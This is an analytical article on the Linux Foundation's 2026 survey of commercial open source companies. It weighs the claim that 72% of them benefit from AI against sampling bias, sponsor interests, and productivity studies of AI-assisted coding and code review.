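# The Linux Foundation's 2026 survey of commercial open source companies and the effect of AI on their business

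## What commercial open source companies are and why AI matters to them

*The State of Commercial Open Source 2026* is a survey report on businesses that give away the code of their main product. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit organisation that hosts open source projects, published it on 10 November 2026 at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon. Its researchers and the venture capital firm Serena surveyed 225 founders and leaders of these businesses. The announcement led with the findings that 72% of respondents said AI had helped their company more than it had hurt it, and that 57% named brand recognition and trust as their top competitive advantage. Another 8% said AI had hurt their company more than it had helped, according to extracts from the announcement in Slashdot's *How Will AI Affect Open Source Development?* (2026).

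A commercial open source (COSS) company builds its main product on software whose source code it publishes. Others may copy that code, change it and in most cases sell it, so these companies have always had to charge for something other than the code itself. AI systems that write programs at very low cost are now pushing the rest of the software industry towards the same problem.

The Linux Foundation hosts the Linux operating system, Kubernetes, which manages programs across large groups of computers, and PyTorch, a toolkit for building AI models. Companies pay to be members, and the foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) forecast revenue of $311 million for the year, including $133 million from memberships and donations. People from Red Hat, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI sit on its board. Matthieu Lavergne, one of the 2026 report's three authors, is a partner at Serena, a European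 fund that manages €1 billion and has invested in more than 100 startups, according to the Linux Foundation's (2025) announcement of the previous year's edition. Amazon Web Services, Red Hat, Futurewei and two bodies inside the Linux Foundation sponsored the work. All of these organisations stand to gain when open source does well, which is a good reason to check the survey's positive headline against other evidence.

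### Source code and licences

Source code is the text that programmers write, in a language such as Python or C, and that other programs turn into instructions for a machine. A customer who receives only the machine instructions can run a program but can hardly read or change it. Frustration with that arrangement led to the free software movement, a story that the developer Hayden Bleasel (2026) retells in *The value of open source*. In 1980 the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got a new Xerox printer. Richard Stallman, a programmer there, had altered the old printer's software to tell people when their print jobs were done. He could not do the same for the new one, because Xerox's code was secret and the one person he found who had a copy had signed a nondisclosure agreement. Stallman later wrote the GNU General Public License (GPL), which Linus Torvalds used to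 share the code that became Linux.

Copyright law normally reserves the right to copy and adapt a program for its owner. An open source licence gives everyone that right in advance. The usual standard for open source is a ten-point definition from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), a nonprofit that approves licences. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists the points, which include free redistribution, access to the source code, permission to make derived works, and no discrimination against persons, groups or fields of endeavour. Because of the ban on discrimination, a company that publishes its product under an OSI-approved licence cannot forbid competitors, such as large cloud providers, from selling it.

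The MIT, GPL and AGPL licences don't require users to pay, but they set different conditions. The MIT licence requires little more than a copyright notice, so a rival may build the code into a closed product. The GPL requires anyone who distributes a changed version to pass on its source code under the same terms. The stricter AGPL extends that duty to anyone who changes the software and runs it as an online service.

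People who count and fund these companies use "open source" more loosely than the OSI does. Boysel, Lavergne and Trifiro (2025) collected financial data on more than 800 venture-funded companies for the first edition of the series, *The State of Commercial Open Source 2025*. They included companies with OSI-approved licences, but also those that release "open weights" and those whose products combine a meaningful open component with proprietary features. Weights are the numbers that an AI model acquires in training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model, but they don't show how it was made. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open AI releases and found that none included the information about training data that the OSI's definition requires.

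The investment totals depend on how commercial open source is defined. Boysel and colleagues put venture investment in the category at $26.4 billion for 2024, across 211 deals. About $11 billion of that went to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and $9.5 billion to the data company Databricks, which leaves less than $6 billion for all the others. A strict reading of the OSI's ten points would exclude xAI and cut the total by about two fifths. The welcome page of the Linux Foundation's *2026 COSS Survey* (2026) invites founders and enterprise leaders to describe a company built around an open source project but does not define the term, so a founder whose product is only partly open could answer in good faith.

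### How a company lives on software that anyone may copy

Red Hat, a familiar example, combines Linux and many other open source programs into an operating system for businesses and publishes the source code. A bank can run Linux without paying Red Hat, but many banks buy a subscription because it includes tested updates, years of security fixes and somebody to call when a system fails. IBM bought Red Hat in 2019 for $34 billion.

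A survey of buyers supports this. OpenLogic, which sells support for open source software, asked organisations that use a proprietary version of an open source product what kept them from switching to the open one. The most common answer, at 44%, was professional support and maintenance. The result suits OpenLogic's business, but it is plausible because an organisation without the staff to follow every patch has to get that work from someone else.

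Commercial open source companies mainly earn money in three ways:

- **Support and services.** The software is free, and customers pay for help, maintenance, training or guarantees.
- **Managed cloud.** The company runs the open source software for its customers and charges for the service, which spares them the work of installing, updating and backing it up.
- **Open core.** The main software is open, and the company sells some added features under a proprietary licence. These are often features that only a large organisation needs, such as central control over who may log in.

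Most of the companies in the survey use more than one of these approaches. In each, the free code brings in users, and the company charges some of them for something they cannot simply download.

### The question that cheap code raises

The Linux Foundation began its announcement by saying that AI now writes code almost for free, and then asked, "if code costs next to nothing, where does the value of software lie?" The premise is exaggerated, but less so each year. In October 2026 the foundation announced another of its surveys under the headline *New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time in Half*. Bleasel gives more drastic cases, such as an employee of the database company Neon who used AI to rebuild the firm's customer console in about half a day, for around $100, to make the point that the service behind the console was the real product.

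AI clearly threatens conventional software companies, because their prices depend on competitors needing years to write a similar program. Commercial open source companies never had that protection, since their code was free to copy from the first day. Bleasel notes that AI lowers the cost of copying, which was never high for open source. He traces the value of open source to other things: the trust that comes from being able to read the code, the freedom to repair it oneself, the community around it, a hosted version, and the people who spent years on the problem. The AI company Anthropic bought Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, even though Bun had no revenue and its licence would have let Anthropic take the code for free. Bleasel thinks Anthropic paid for the people who worked on it.

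Red Hat's Jason Brooks makes a related point in RedMonk's *Somebody is always paying the token bill* (2026), an interview that Red Hat sponsored. He argues that writing code may now cost almost nothing, but getting another person to accept it is still expensive. If he is right, customers will keep paying for judgement and responsibility after they stop paying for the writing of code. It is less clear whether the companies that wrote the open code will receive that money.

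### Reasons to expect harm

AI has made code cheap to write, which makes a new kind of copying possible. A licence covers the text of a program, but an AI agent can study what the program does, using its documentation and tests as a guide, and write a new one that behaves the same way. Developers call the result a "slop fork", after "fork", a separate project that starts from a copy of another project's code. AGPL obligations don't apply to a new version that copies only the behaviour, and the same technique can reproduce the paid features of an open core product. The legal position is unsettled. In March 2026 the maintainer of chardet, a small program that detects how a text file encodes its characters, rewrote it with Anthropic's Claude and moved it from a licence with sharing requirements to the permissive MIT licence. The original author objected that the rewrite was not independent.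 Two open source lawyers leaned towards the maintainer, but no court had ruled by the end of October. If a company relies mainly on a licence to hold off competitors, Bleasel advises it not to count on that protection for much longer.

Companies may also lose contact with their users. Tailwind Labs maintains Tailwind CSS, a free toolkit for styling web pages, and sells commercial products to the toolkit's users, who discover them while reading the online documentation. A developer whose AI assistant already knows Tailwind has little reason to open the documentation. In January 2026 the company's chief executive, Adam Wathan, wrote that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%, while use of the toolkit was at a record high; the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the statement on his blog. Wathan laid off three of his four engineers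 and blamed AI, as The Decoder reported in *Tailwind's shattered business model is a grim warning*. This is one company's own account, and lost visits may not explain all of the fall in revenue. Tailwind's paid products are largely ready-made page designs, which an AI assistant can also produce. The company probably lost sales both because fewer people saw its products and because AI could replace them, which would be consistent with revenue falling twice as steeply as traffic.

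### Reasons to expect gain

The same tools lower the companies' own costs. A small firm with a large codebase can fix faults and add features in fewer hours, and since it never charged for the code, it loses no income when code gets cheaper. Bleasel borrows an argument from the programmer Joel Spolsky, who wrote in 2002 that demand for a product rises when the things people use alongside it become cheaper. Cheap software has to be hosted and maintained, and commercial open source companies sell both services.

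AI also seems to increase the use of open source components. Slashdot quotes a 2026 report from the Open Source Security Foundation, another Linux Foundation body, in which 60% of surveyed teams said that AI coding assistants had increased the number of external packages in their code. These are ready-made pieces of software from outside the organisation, and most are open source. Some of this use brings in business for open source companies. At Supabase, which offers an open source database platform as a managed service, AI tools create more than 60% of new databases. An agent could set up the same software on a rented server, but somebody would then have to keep it running, and Bleasel observes that many agents choose the hosted version. Lavergne, an investor in the field whose fund depends on this forecast being right, goes further and expects agents to become the largest users of open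 source.

### Weighing the two

In *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, economists Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) tried to work out which force is stronger. They built a mathematical model of developers who decide whether to start a project and, once they know how good it is, whether to publish it. They use "vibe coding" to mean building software through an AI agent that selects and combines the packages. In the model, vibe coding lowers the cost of new projects by making existing software easier to build on. But it also reduces the number of users who deal with a project directly, and therefore the attention, reputation and sales leads that reward the developer.

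Let *v* be the share of users who reach the software through an agent. If only direct users bring a reward, the average reward per user falls from π₀ to π₀(1 − *v*). Koren and colleagues work through the case of *v* = 0.7, with the other quantities estimated from earlier studies. Development then costs about 12% less, which could make up for a fall of about 11% in the reward per user, but the reward falls by 70%. In the long run, the number of published packages also falls by 70%, and their average quality declines. If instead only professional developers use AI and the final users still deal with projects directly, costs fall, rewards hold, and more and better software appears.

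The grim result depends heavily on the assumption about rewards. Koren and colleagues calculate that if users who come through agents pay nothing, new projects will keep appearing at the old rate only if at least 84% of revenue comes from sources that do not depend on how people reach the software, such as enterprise licences or grants. They consider this a demanding condition for open source as a whole, where many projects rely on visibility alone. Their model also leaves out a separate enterprise software sector, where they note that vendors can charge for access directly. Many commercial open source companies sell such enterprise products. A customer with a support contract keeps paying whether its programmers read the documentation or leave that to an agent, but new customers may be harder to find if the company 
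relied on its documentation to attract them.

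## How the survey was made and what the 72% figure can show

The Linux Foundation collected the 225 answers through an anonymous online form, which took about 15 minutes and was available in English, simplified Chinese and Japanese. On the welcome page, the foundation told visitors to expect questions about their company and project, their business model, defensibility and licensing, and the difficulties of building a business around open source. Respondents whose company had several commercial open source projects answered for the one they considered most important.

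The survey's welcome page did not mention AI, and respondents expected to talk about how their companies make money. This makes the 72% figure a little more trustworthy, because a survey announced as an AI survey would have attracted people with strong feelings on the subject.

Respondents who completed the survey received a discount code for one of the foundation's online courses or certification exams, provided they registered before 30 September 2026. Each complete response also helped fund travel for developers who could not otherwise afford to attend open source events. Neither reward depended on the answers given, but both appeal mainly to people who already take the foundation's courses or attend its events. Someone without a company could also have filled in the survey just to get the discount.

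The Japanese notice about the survey, on the Linux Foundation's *Articles about Open source jp* page, is dated 27 March 2026. That date and the September deadline for the discount suggest that most people answered in the spring or summer. The earliest answers could therefore have been more than seven months old when the foundation published the results on 10 November, and respondents' opinions about AI may have changed by then.

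### Who answered

The Linux Foundation's research arm says it relies on "community networks", among other sources. The foundation has a public page listing its open surveys, and it offers event and training discounts to people who join its research forum and take its surveys. Serena may also have passed the form on to founders it knew. The sample was therefore probably opt-in, made up of people who saw the invitation and chose to accept it. A founder who follows the foundation's news was more likely to see the invitation than one who has never dealt with the foundation.

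The published results can be used to roughly estimate how many respondents had venture capital. According to the extracts in Slashdot, 53% of companies with venture capital use open core, compared with 38% of the others and 43% overall. If *x* is the share of respondents with venture capital, then 53*x* + 38(1 − *x*) = 43, so *x* is one third, or about 75 of the 225 respondents. Because the published percentages are rounded, the share could be anywhere from 27% to 40%.

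A similar calculation limits how many of the companies could have been small. Managed cloud is a source of income for 35% of companies with less than $5 million in annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of their current subscriptions), for 66% of those above $20 million, and for 49% overall. If the percentage for mid-sized companies lies between 35% and 66%, the smallest companies make up at most slightly more than half of the sample. Both calculations assume that nearly everyone answered the relevant questions. If so, most companies in the sample probably had no venture capital, and at least a large minority already had substantial sales.

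It would be just as useful to know how many respondents sell AI products. In the first edition of the series, Boysel and colleagues listed the largest recent funding rounds among commercial open source companies, and five of the fourteen companies on the list worked in AI. A founder who sells tools for running AI models owes the whole business to AI and will almost certainly report a positive effect, while the effect is less obvious to a founder who sells accounting software. If many AI companies took part, the 72% partly reflects their share of the sample.

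The Linux Foundation has put the survey data on Zenodo, a public archive for research data, so outsiders can recalculate the results and compare different groups of companies. This guards against selective reporting, but it can't make up for missing answers from people who never opened the survey.

### Who wrote and paid for the report

Lavergne of Serena wrote the report with Sam Boysel of the Linux Foundation and Anni Lai of the LF AI & Data Foundation, which hosts open source AI projects within the Linux Foundation. Stormy Peters of Amazon Web Services (AWS) wrote the foreword. LF AI & Data and AWS both sponsored the work, as did Red Hat, Futurewei and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), another Linux Foundation body, which looks after Kubernetes.

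The sponsors and authors have different interests in the results. The Linux Foundation and its two sub-foundations can recruit paying members more easily when open source looks like good business. Serena's holdings in open source companies are worth more if other investors believe AI will help those companies. A fund also loses money by deceiving itself, which gives Serena a reason to learn the truth but not necessarily to publish it. Red Hat would like its customers to think its business model has a future. Futurewei, a US research company owned by the Chinese technology group Huawei, works with the Linux Foundation on several other studies of open source and AI.

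AWS has more at stake in the survey's findings about openness than in the 72% figure, because it gains when other companies keep their code open, even if those companies struggle. It sells hosted versions of open source programs, sometimes in competition with the companies that wrote them. It also commissioned the foundation's researchers to study how well people knew OpenSearch, AWS's fork of the search program Elasticsearch.

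None of this means that anyone altered the answers, but sponsors and authors have more influence over which questions a survey asks and which results go into the headline. The Linux Foundation also publishes less positive findings about AI. In the week of the commercial open source report, its security body was promoting a study in which 58% of surveyed teams said they shipped code faster than security reviews could keep up. LF AI & Data had supported that study too. But the security body was offering new guidance on the same problem, so it stood to benefit from that finding, as Serena does from the positive results in the commercial open source report.

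### What the percentages count

Of the 225 respondents, 162 (72%) gave a positive overall verdict on AI's effect, 18 (8%) gave a negative one, and 45 (20%) gave neither. Those 45 may have seen no effect, seen gains and losses that cancelled out, or not known what the effect was. A company unaffected by AI is in a safer position than one that has lost customers and made up for it by cutting costs.

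The headline of the Linux Foundation's announcement attributes the result to "72% of Commercial Open Source Companies", while the summary below it refers, more accurately, to 72% of respondents. The form collected nothing that could identify a person or an employer, so the answers alone do not show whether two founders of the same company both took part, or whether a company exists at all. Anonymity also meant that a founder could admit AI was hurting sales without worrying that investors or customers would find out.

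The foundation also describes the result in two slightly different ways. In the announcement, respondents "report a net positive impact from AI", which sounds like something that has already happened. On the report's web page, they "view AI as a net tailwind", which could include hopes for next year. A founder whose sales have not changed but who expects them to rise sharply would fit only the second description.

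A net judgement is hard to make. The respondent has to weigh hours saved in programming against customers the company failed to win, and the two have no common unit. Respondents also can't easily know what would have happened without AI. If a database company's sales grew by a fifth while its customers were building AI applications, its founder may credit AI with all of that growth, although some of it would have happened anyway. People also tend to notice the time they save each day sooner than the customers they fail to win. This may have affected quite a few answers, since respondents named internal productivity as AI's main benefit more often than any market gain.

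The survey also counts every answer equally, so the companies could lose revenue overall even with 72% of founders positive about AI's effect and 8% negative. A founder whose programmers save an hour a week adds as much to the 72% as one whose revenue has doubled, and Tailwind Labs, which lost close to 80% of its revenue, would add one person to the 8%. If all 225 companies were the same size, and AI raised revenue by 5% at each of the 162 with a positive answer, cut it by 80% at each of the 18 with a negative one, and left it unchanged at the other 45, total revenue would fall by 2.8%. The gains would have to reach nearly 9% per company for the group to break even. These amounts are invented, and losses as heavy as Tailwind's are probably rare.

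### Chance and selection bias

If the foundation had picked 225 companies at random from a complete list, and all of them had answered, the only error would come from chance in the selection. The standard formula for the margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer and *n* is the number of respondents. With *p* = 0.72 and *n* = 225, the margin would be 5.9 percentage points, so the true share would probably lie between 66% and 78%. For the 8%, the margin would be about 3.5 points. Smaller groups have wider margins. Among the 75 or so respondents with venture capital, a result of 72% would have a margin of about 10 points.

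But nobody has a complete list of commercial open source companies, and the foundation did not choose respondents at random. The formula accounts only for chance, not for selection bias, which arises when the people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. Surveying ten thousand volunteers instead of 225 would not by itself remove this bias.

The responses seem likely to overrepresent companies that are doing well, though no published figure shows by how much. A founder who has just laid off most of the engineers has little time for a survey about business strategy and may not want to discuss it, while one whose company is growing may enjoy describing how it grew. Unhappy people sometimes fill in surveys to complain, and this one did ask about difficulties, but that effect is probably weaker.

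If companies that AI had hurt were half as likely to answer as the rest, the 18 negative answers would represent 36 companies, and the total would rise from 225 to 243. The 162 positive answers would then make up 67% of the total instead of 72%, and the negative share would be 15% instead of 8%. The table gives the results for other assumptions.

| Assumption about who answered | Positive | Negative | Neither |
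|---|---|---|---|
| All equally likely (the published result) | 72% | 8% | 20% |
| Hurt companies half as likely as the rest | 67% | 15% | 19% |
| Hurt companies a quarter as likely as the rest | 58% | 26% | 16% |
| Helped companies twice as likely as the rest | 56% | 13% | 31% |
| Helped companies twice as likely, and hurt companies half as likely, as those in between | 50% | 22% | 28% |

*Rounding means that a row may not add up to exactly 100%.*

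Uneven response rates are unlikely to change the finding that AI helped more companies than it hurt. The two groups would be equal in size only if the hurt companies had been one ninth as likely to answer the survey as the helped ones. Even a founder in serious trouble is probably not that much harder to reach.

The size of the majority is less secure. The majority would disappear if companies that AI had helped were about 2.6 times as likely to answer as everyone else, which is plausible for a voluntary survey that went out through a friendly organisation. Extra responses from these companies could distort the 72% figure more than missing responses from companies that AI had hurt, because the sample contains many more companies that were helped. A cautious reader could put the true share of companies that AI has helped anywhere from about half to three quarters.

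### Companies that could not answer

The survey has survivorship bias. Its respondents were leaders whose companies had lasted until 2026, so any company that AI had put out of business by then could not add a negative answer. Reweighting the answers cannot correct this, because it helps only with companies that had some chance of taking part.

Companies that give up open source can drop out of the survey as well. Cal.com, which makes scheduling software, closed its source code in April 2026, shortly after the Japanese notice appeared. Bleasel mentions it in a passage on developers who fear that an AI agent could rebuild their product from what they publish. After that, its founders might reasonably have ignored an invitation to a survey of commercial open source companies. Leaving open source does not prove that AI has harmed a business, and Cal.com may do well with closed code. But if AI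 pushes a company to close its code, that is surely relevant to whether AI threatens commercial open source.

A small number of missing companies would noticeably change the results. If AI had caused another 25 companies to close or leave open source, counting them with the 225 respondents would lower the positive share from 72% to 65% and raise the negative share from 8% to 17%. The real number of such companies is unknown, and it could be much lower than 25 for every 225, since a business with long support contracts can survive for years after new sales stop.

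New companies push the figure the other way. Founders who started an open source business in the past two or three years did so when AI was already changing the market, and many chose a product that would benefit from it. These companies belong in any description of the industry in 2026, but their answers are little evidence of how AI affected companies that already existed.

### Why there is no trend yet

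The Linux Foundation calls the 2026 report its second annual study of commercial open source, but there is no figure from last year to compare with the 72% because the first edition included no survey about AI. For that edition, Boysel and colleagues used investment records from 2000 to 2024, supplied by the data company PitchBook. They followed each company from its first round of venture capital to its sale or stock market listing, if it had one, and compared the group with closed source companies of similar age, region and sector. To study the projects' communities, they added nearly three years of records from GitHub, the site where most open source projects keep their code. These records covered 6,432 code collections belonging to 764 organisations and included measures such as the number of contributors and how often new versions appeared.

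The two editions also cover different kinds of companies. Every company in the 2025 data had venture capital, compared with perhaps a third of those in the 2026 survey. Even if both editions had included a question about AI, a difference in the results could have come from the different mix of companies.

The older method would suit the AI question better in some respects. Investment records do not depend on a founder's mood or willingness to fill in a form, and a company's funding rounds can stay on record after it has closed. The first edition also had a comparison group, which the 72% figure lacks. If 72% of closed source software companies would also call AI a net benefit, the result is not specific to open source. Researchers could extend the 2025 records through 2026 and check whether open source companies have raised money, grown or closed at different rates from similar closed source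 ones since AI agents became common.

The foundation could also ask founders the same question every year. Because the form is anonymous, it could not track individual companies, but it could see whether the overall split was changing.

### Does the survey prove that AI is no threat?

Chris Aniszczyk, the chief technology officer of CNCF, claimed much more than the data allow when he said in the announcement that the findings "prove that AI isn't a threat to commercial open source software" and called AI "an accelerating tailwind". He also has an interest in that conclusion, though this alone doesn't make it wrong. CNCF sponsored the report, and promoting open source is part of his work. In his foreword to the Linux Foundation's *2025 Open Source ROI Survey*, he wrote that he hoped its findings would help open source advocates show the business value of contributing.

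The foundation would need at least two measurements to show that anything is "accelerating", and it has one. Eighteen respondents said AI had already done their company more harm than good, which counts against the claim that AI "isn't a threat". That claim is also about the future, while the respondents were judging their situation in 2026. A company can gain from AI this year and lose to it later, because cheaper programming cuts its costs at once, while a competitor's substitute may take a year or two to win over customers. Koren, Békés and colleagues modelled both a fall in costs and a fall in rewards, and a founder who had so far felt only the fall in costs would have answered the survey positively.

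Company leaders do not see everything that happens in a project. Another Linux Foundation survey found that poor AI-generated contributions harm large open source projects most, and that their maintainers now rank burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*).

Lavergne says the founders mostly see AI as a productivity gain today, and he presents his much bigger hopes for AI agents as a forecast. His account fits the survey answers better than Aniszczyk's does.

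The survey is evidence against the most pessimistic view, that AI had already damaged most commercial open source companies by the middle of 2026. If AI had hurt most of the companies still in business, the ones it hurt must have been less than one eleventh as likely as the others to answer the survey. At least about 160 respondents believed that AI had done their company more good than harm, and they ran businesses of very different sizes, with and without venture capital. Many may be overestimating the benefit, but it is unlikely that nearly all of them had failed to notice serious damage to their own revenue.

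## What AI changes in development work

Among the founders who thought AI had helped them, 73% named internal productivity as a benefit, the most common answer, while 46% named market expansion and 39% named new ways of earning money, according to the extracts in Slashdot. These shares add up to more than 100%, so respondents could pick several benefits. At least 27% must have picked productivity but not market expansion.

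Like the 72%, this figure is a share of founders and doesn't measure how much each company gained. It represents about 164 people if all 225 respondents answered the question, but about 118 if the foundation asked only those whose overall verdict was positive. Internal productivity could also include faster bookkeeping or marketing, but most founders were probably thinking of programming, since they run software companies and AI tools are more advanced in programming than in most office work.

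### What "growing on net" means for jobs

AI roles were the only hiring category growing on net among these companies. In surveys of employers, a net figure usually means the share of organisations that add people minus the share that cut them. In an earlier report on technical staff, the Linux Foundation (2025) found that 2.7 times as many organisations had expanded their workforce because of AI as had reduced it, a net effect of +21%. These figures imply that about 33% had added staff and about 12% had cut them. The other 55% had presumably done neither.

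If the 2026 survey used the term in the same way, more companies were adding AI roles than cutting them, while for every other kind of job, at least as many companies were cutting as adding. This could happen without mass layoffs, since a category in which 10% of companies add people, 10% cut them and 80% do nothing has a net figure of zero. The measure also ignores the number of people involved, so a company that hires thirty support engineers is offset by one that lets a single engineer go. Job titles also change, and a company that wanted a database programmer in 2023 may now advertise for an "AI engineer" to do much the same work.

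The result suggests that founders were not generally using savings from AI to build bigger teams. It can't show whether AI was the reason for limited hiring, since a company might put off hiring because its staff get more done or because its sales have stalled.

Another Linux Foundation report was more optimistic about technical jobs in general. It projected a net increase of 31% in technical hiring for 2026, and 8% for entry-level IT roles. These forecasts aren't specific to open source companies. In the same report, the foundation, which sells training, recommends training existing staff over hiring new people.

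### From writing code to releasing it

A change to a program goes through several steps before a customer can use it. It usually starts as an issue, a short description of a bug or a requested feature. A developer works on a separate copy of the code and saves the work as a series of commits, small bundles of related changes. The developer then opens a pull request. Automated tests run, another developer reviews the change and may ask for corrections, and somebody merges it into the main code. Later the team packages many merged changes into a numbered release. Customers generally install releases, so they don't benefit from a change while it waits in a queue.

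AI saves the most time at the beginning of development work, when an agent can read the issue, write the change and write tests for it in minutes. It can also help later by summarising a pull request for the reviewer or checking it for errors. But somebody still has to decide whether the change belongs in the project, whether it will break anything for existing users, and when a release is ready.

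*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much of the gain is left at each of these steps. It combines public GitHub activity with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tool, for more than 100,000 developers between 2022 and 2026. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests the next lines of code; agents that work alongside a developer; and agents that complete a task alone. Almost everyone had access to AI by the end of the period, so developers who seemed not to use it made poor comparisons. The study therefore matches each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier.

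The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three kinds of tool.

| What they counted | Level after adoption, compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. The huge figure for lines of code partly reflects how AI writes, and a longer program isn't necessarily better. The drop in growth from pull requests to releases is more informative, because that is the stage where people review, test and make decisions.

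Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the work coming in from the stage before with human effort. They estimate that the two are hard to swap for each other, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. (An elasticity of zero would mean that one can't replace the other at all.) For a single stage, the standard formula with this elasticity is

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

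where *Y* is the stage's output, *X* is the incoming work, *H* is human effort, and the two halves assume that both matter equally. Start with *X* = *H* = 1, so that *Y* = 1. If AI doubles the incoming work and human effort stays the same, output rises by 21%. If AI makes the incoming work unlimited, output still rises by only 26%. A company that wants more than that has to speed up its reviewers as well as its writers, or let AI take over part of the reviewing.

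Releases are an imperfect measure of what a company delivers. A database company that ships a new version every three months will have the same number of releases however productive its engineers become, though each one may contain far more. So the 30% could understate the gain. But Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the extra software. The number of new applications rose sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store from the middle of 2025, rose mildly on Google Play, and hardly changed on SourceForge, a site that hosts open source programs. Use in the first three months after launch, measured by ratings or downloads, did not increase in any of the four. The new applications may have been poor, or people may need longer to find them.

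These app stores mostly serve individual users, and the data leave out enterprise software, which many commercial open source companies sell. The study is therefore better evidence about how code gets released than about these companies' sales.

The average effect across all developers, including those who rarely use AI, is smaller. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (*Who is using AI to code?*, 2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written functions in more than 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this had raised the quarterly number of code contributions by 3.6%. The gains seemed to go to experienced developers. The paper appeared online in January 2026, so its data predate most of the past year's agents, and the effect is probably larger now.

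### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its several hundred engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records to track 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

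The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise might have happened without AI, so He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed once that developer started using AI, and compared this with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. About 12% came as soon as a developer adopted the tools, and the rest built up over months of use.

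Even the 1.46 figure is uncertain, because developers chose for themselves when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two alternative methods gave average effects of adoption of only about 14% and 18%, and neither was clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use, because they attribute much of the company's rise in early 2026 to the time period instead of AI. The direction of the effect seems reliable, but its size is much less certain.

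Developers don't seem to have responded to the official target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in the number of pull requests. The number that fixed faults grew faster than the total, which is harder to interpret because developers may have been clearing a backlog of old faults or repairing new ones that AI had introduced.

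The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. To keep up, the company gave much of the reviewing to AI. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84% in April 2026, while the share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%. Many of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comments, and the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

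Quality did not visibly suffer. Developers often undo a change that causes trouble with another pull request, called a revert, and the share of reverts did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the same code. Both measures would miss a fault that nobody notices for a year, or working code that no one at the company understands any more. But they do rule out a sudden collapse in quality, even though people were reading much less of the code.

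Commercial open source companies differ from this one in ways that probably make their gains smaller. This company put no limit on spending for AI tools, and its average monthly bill per developer for Claude Code, an AI coding agent, rose from $42 in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026. Pull requests per developer grew to 1.7 times their earlier number over the same months, so the AI cost of each pull request rose about twelvefold. At the April rate, a company with 50 developers would pay about $514,000 a year.

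The age of the code also matters. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in projects started since 2022, and by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. An open source company whose main product is fifteen years old may therefore gain less from AI than its founder expects from reading about start-ups. These estimates are closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, according to He and colleagues.

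### Feeling faster and being faster

All of the evidence so far comes from records of what developers did. The founders' answers instead depend on what they noticed, and developers have badly misjudged their own speed before.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes a study of 16 developers working on 246 tasks in open source projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterward they still believed it had made them 20% faster.

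The slowdown itself no longer holds. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that AI cut task time by about 18% among developers returning from the first experiment and about 4% among new recruits. Neither estimate ruled out no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to do certain tasks without AI and kept those tasks out of the experiment. The tools have improved a great deal since then.

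The misjudgement is a bigger problem for the survey, because founders usually hear about time savings from their engineers and are further from the work than the people who misjudged it in METR's trial. Watching an agent write code feels fast, while the time spent checking it may not feel like part of the same task. The error could have shrunk as the tools improved, but nobody has shown that it has gone.

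### Work that arrives from outside the company

Unlike an ordinary software company, which decides who may change its code, an open source project usually takes pull requests from anyone. When a company employs the project's maintainers, it pays for the time they spend reading these contributions, which AI has made much easier to write.

The Linux Foundation published a survey of open source contributors and maintainers on 20 October 2026. Boysel and Lai, who co-wrote the commercial open source report, also wrote this survey, which Red Hat sponsored. Its 234 respondents included people who did not use AI. Among maintainers, 59% said that contributions had grown since generative AI appeared. In large projects, meaning those with more than 50 contributors, 69% of maintainers said so. Maintainers estimated that 25% of incoming pull requests were low-quality "AI slop", and those in large projects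 estimated 31%.

All of these figures are respondents' judgements, and nobody checked them by grading a sample of pull requests. Accounts of the survey also define slop differently. Zorz describes it as changes that are low quality or AI-generated, which would include good changes written by AI, while the foundation's announcement calls it low-quality. Projects received bad pull requests long before AI, and there is no earlier figure to compare with the 25%. The gap between 25% and 31% is also based on a small number of people, since only some of the 234 respondents were maintainers and fewer worked on large projects.

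Among the same respondents, those who used AI estimated that it roughly halved the time they spent writing code and cut review time by more than 40%. The announcement describes this as a productivity gain of up to 50%, although halving the time per task lets a person do twice as many tasks in the same time. Writing code is only part of the job, so the share of the whole week saved is smaller. For example, a developer who used to spend 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and now needs eight, would save a fifth of the week. About one in five developers said AI slowed them down on the most complex tasks.

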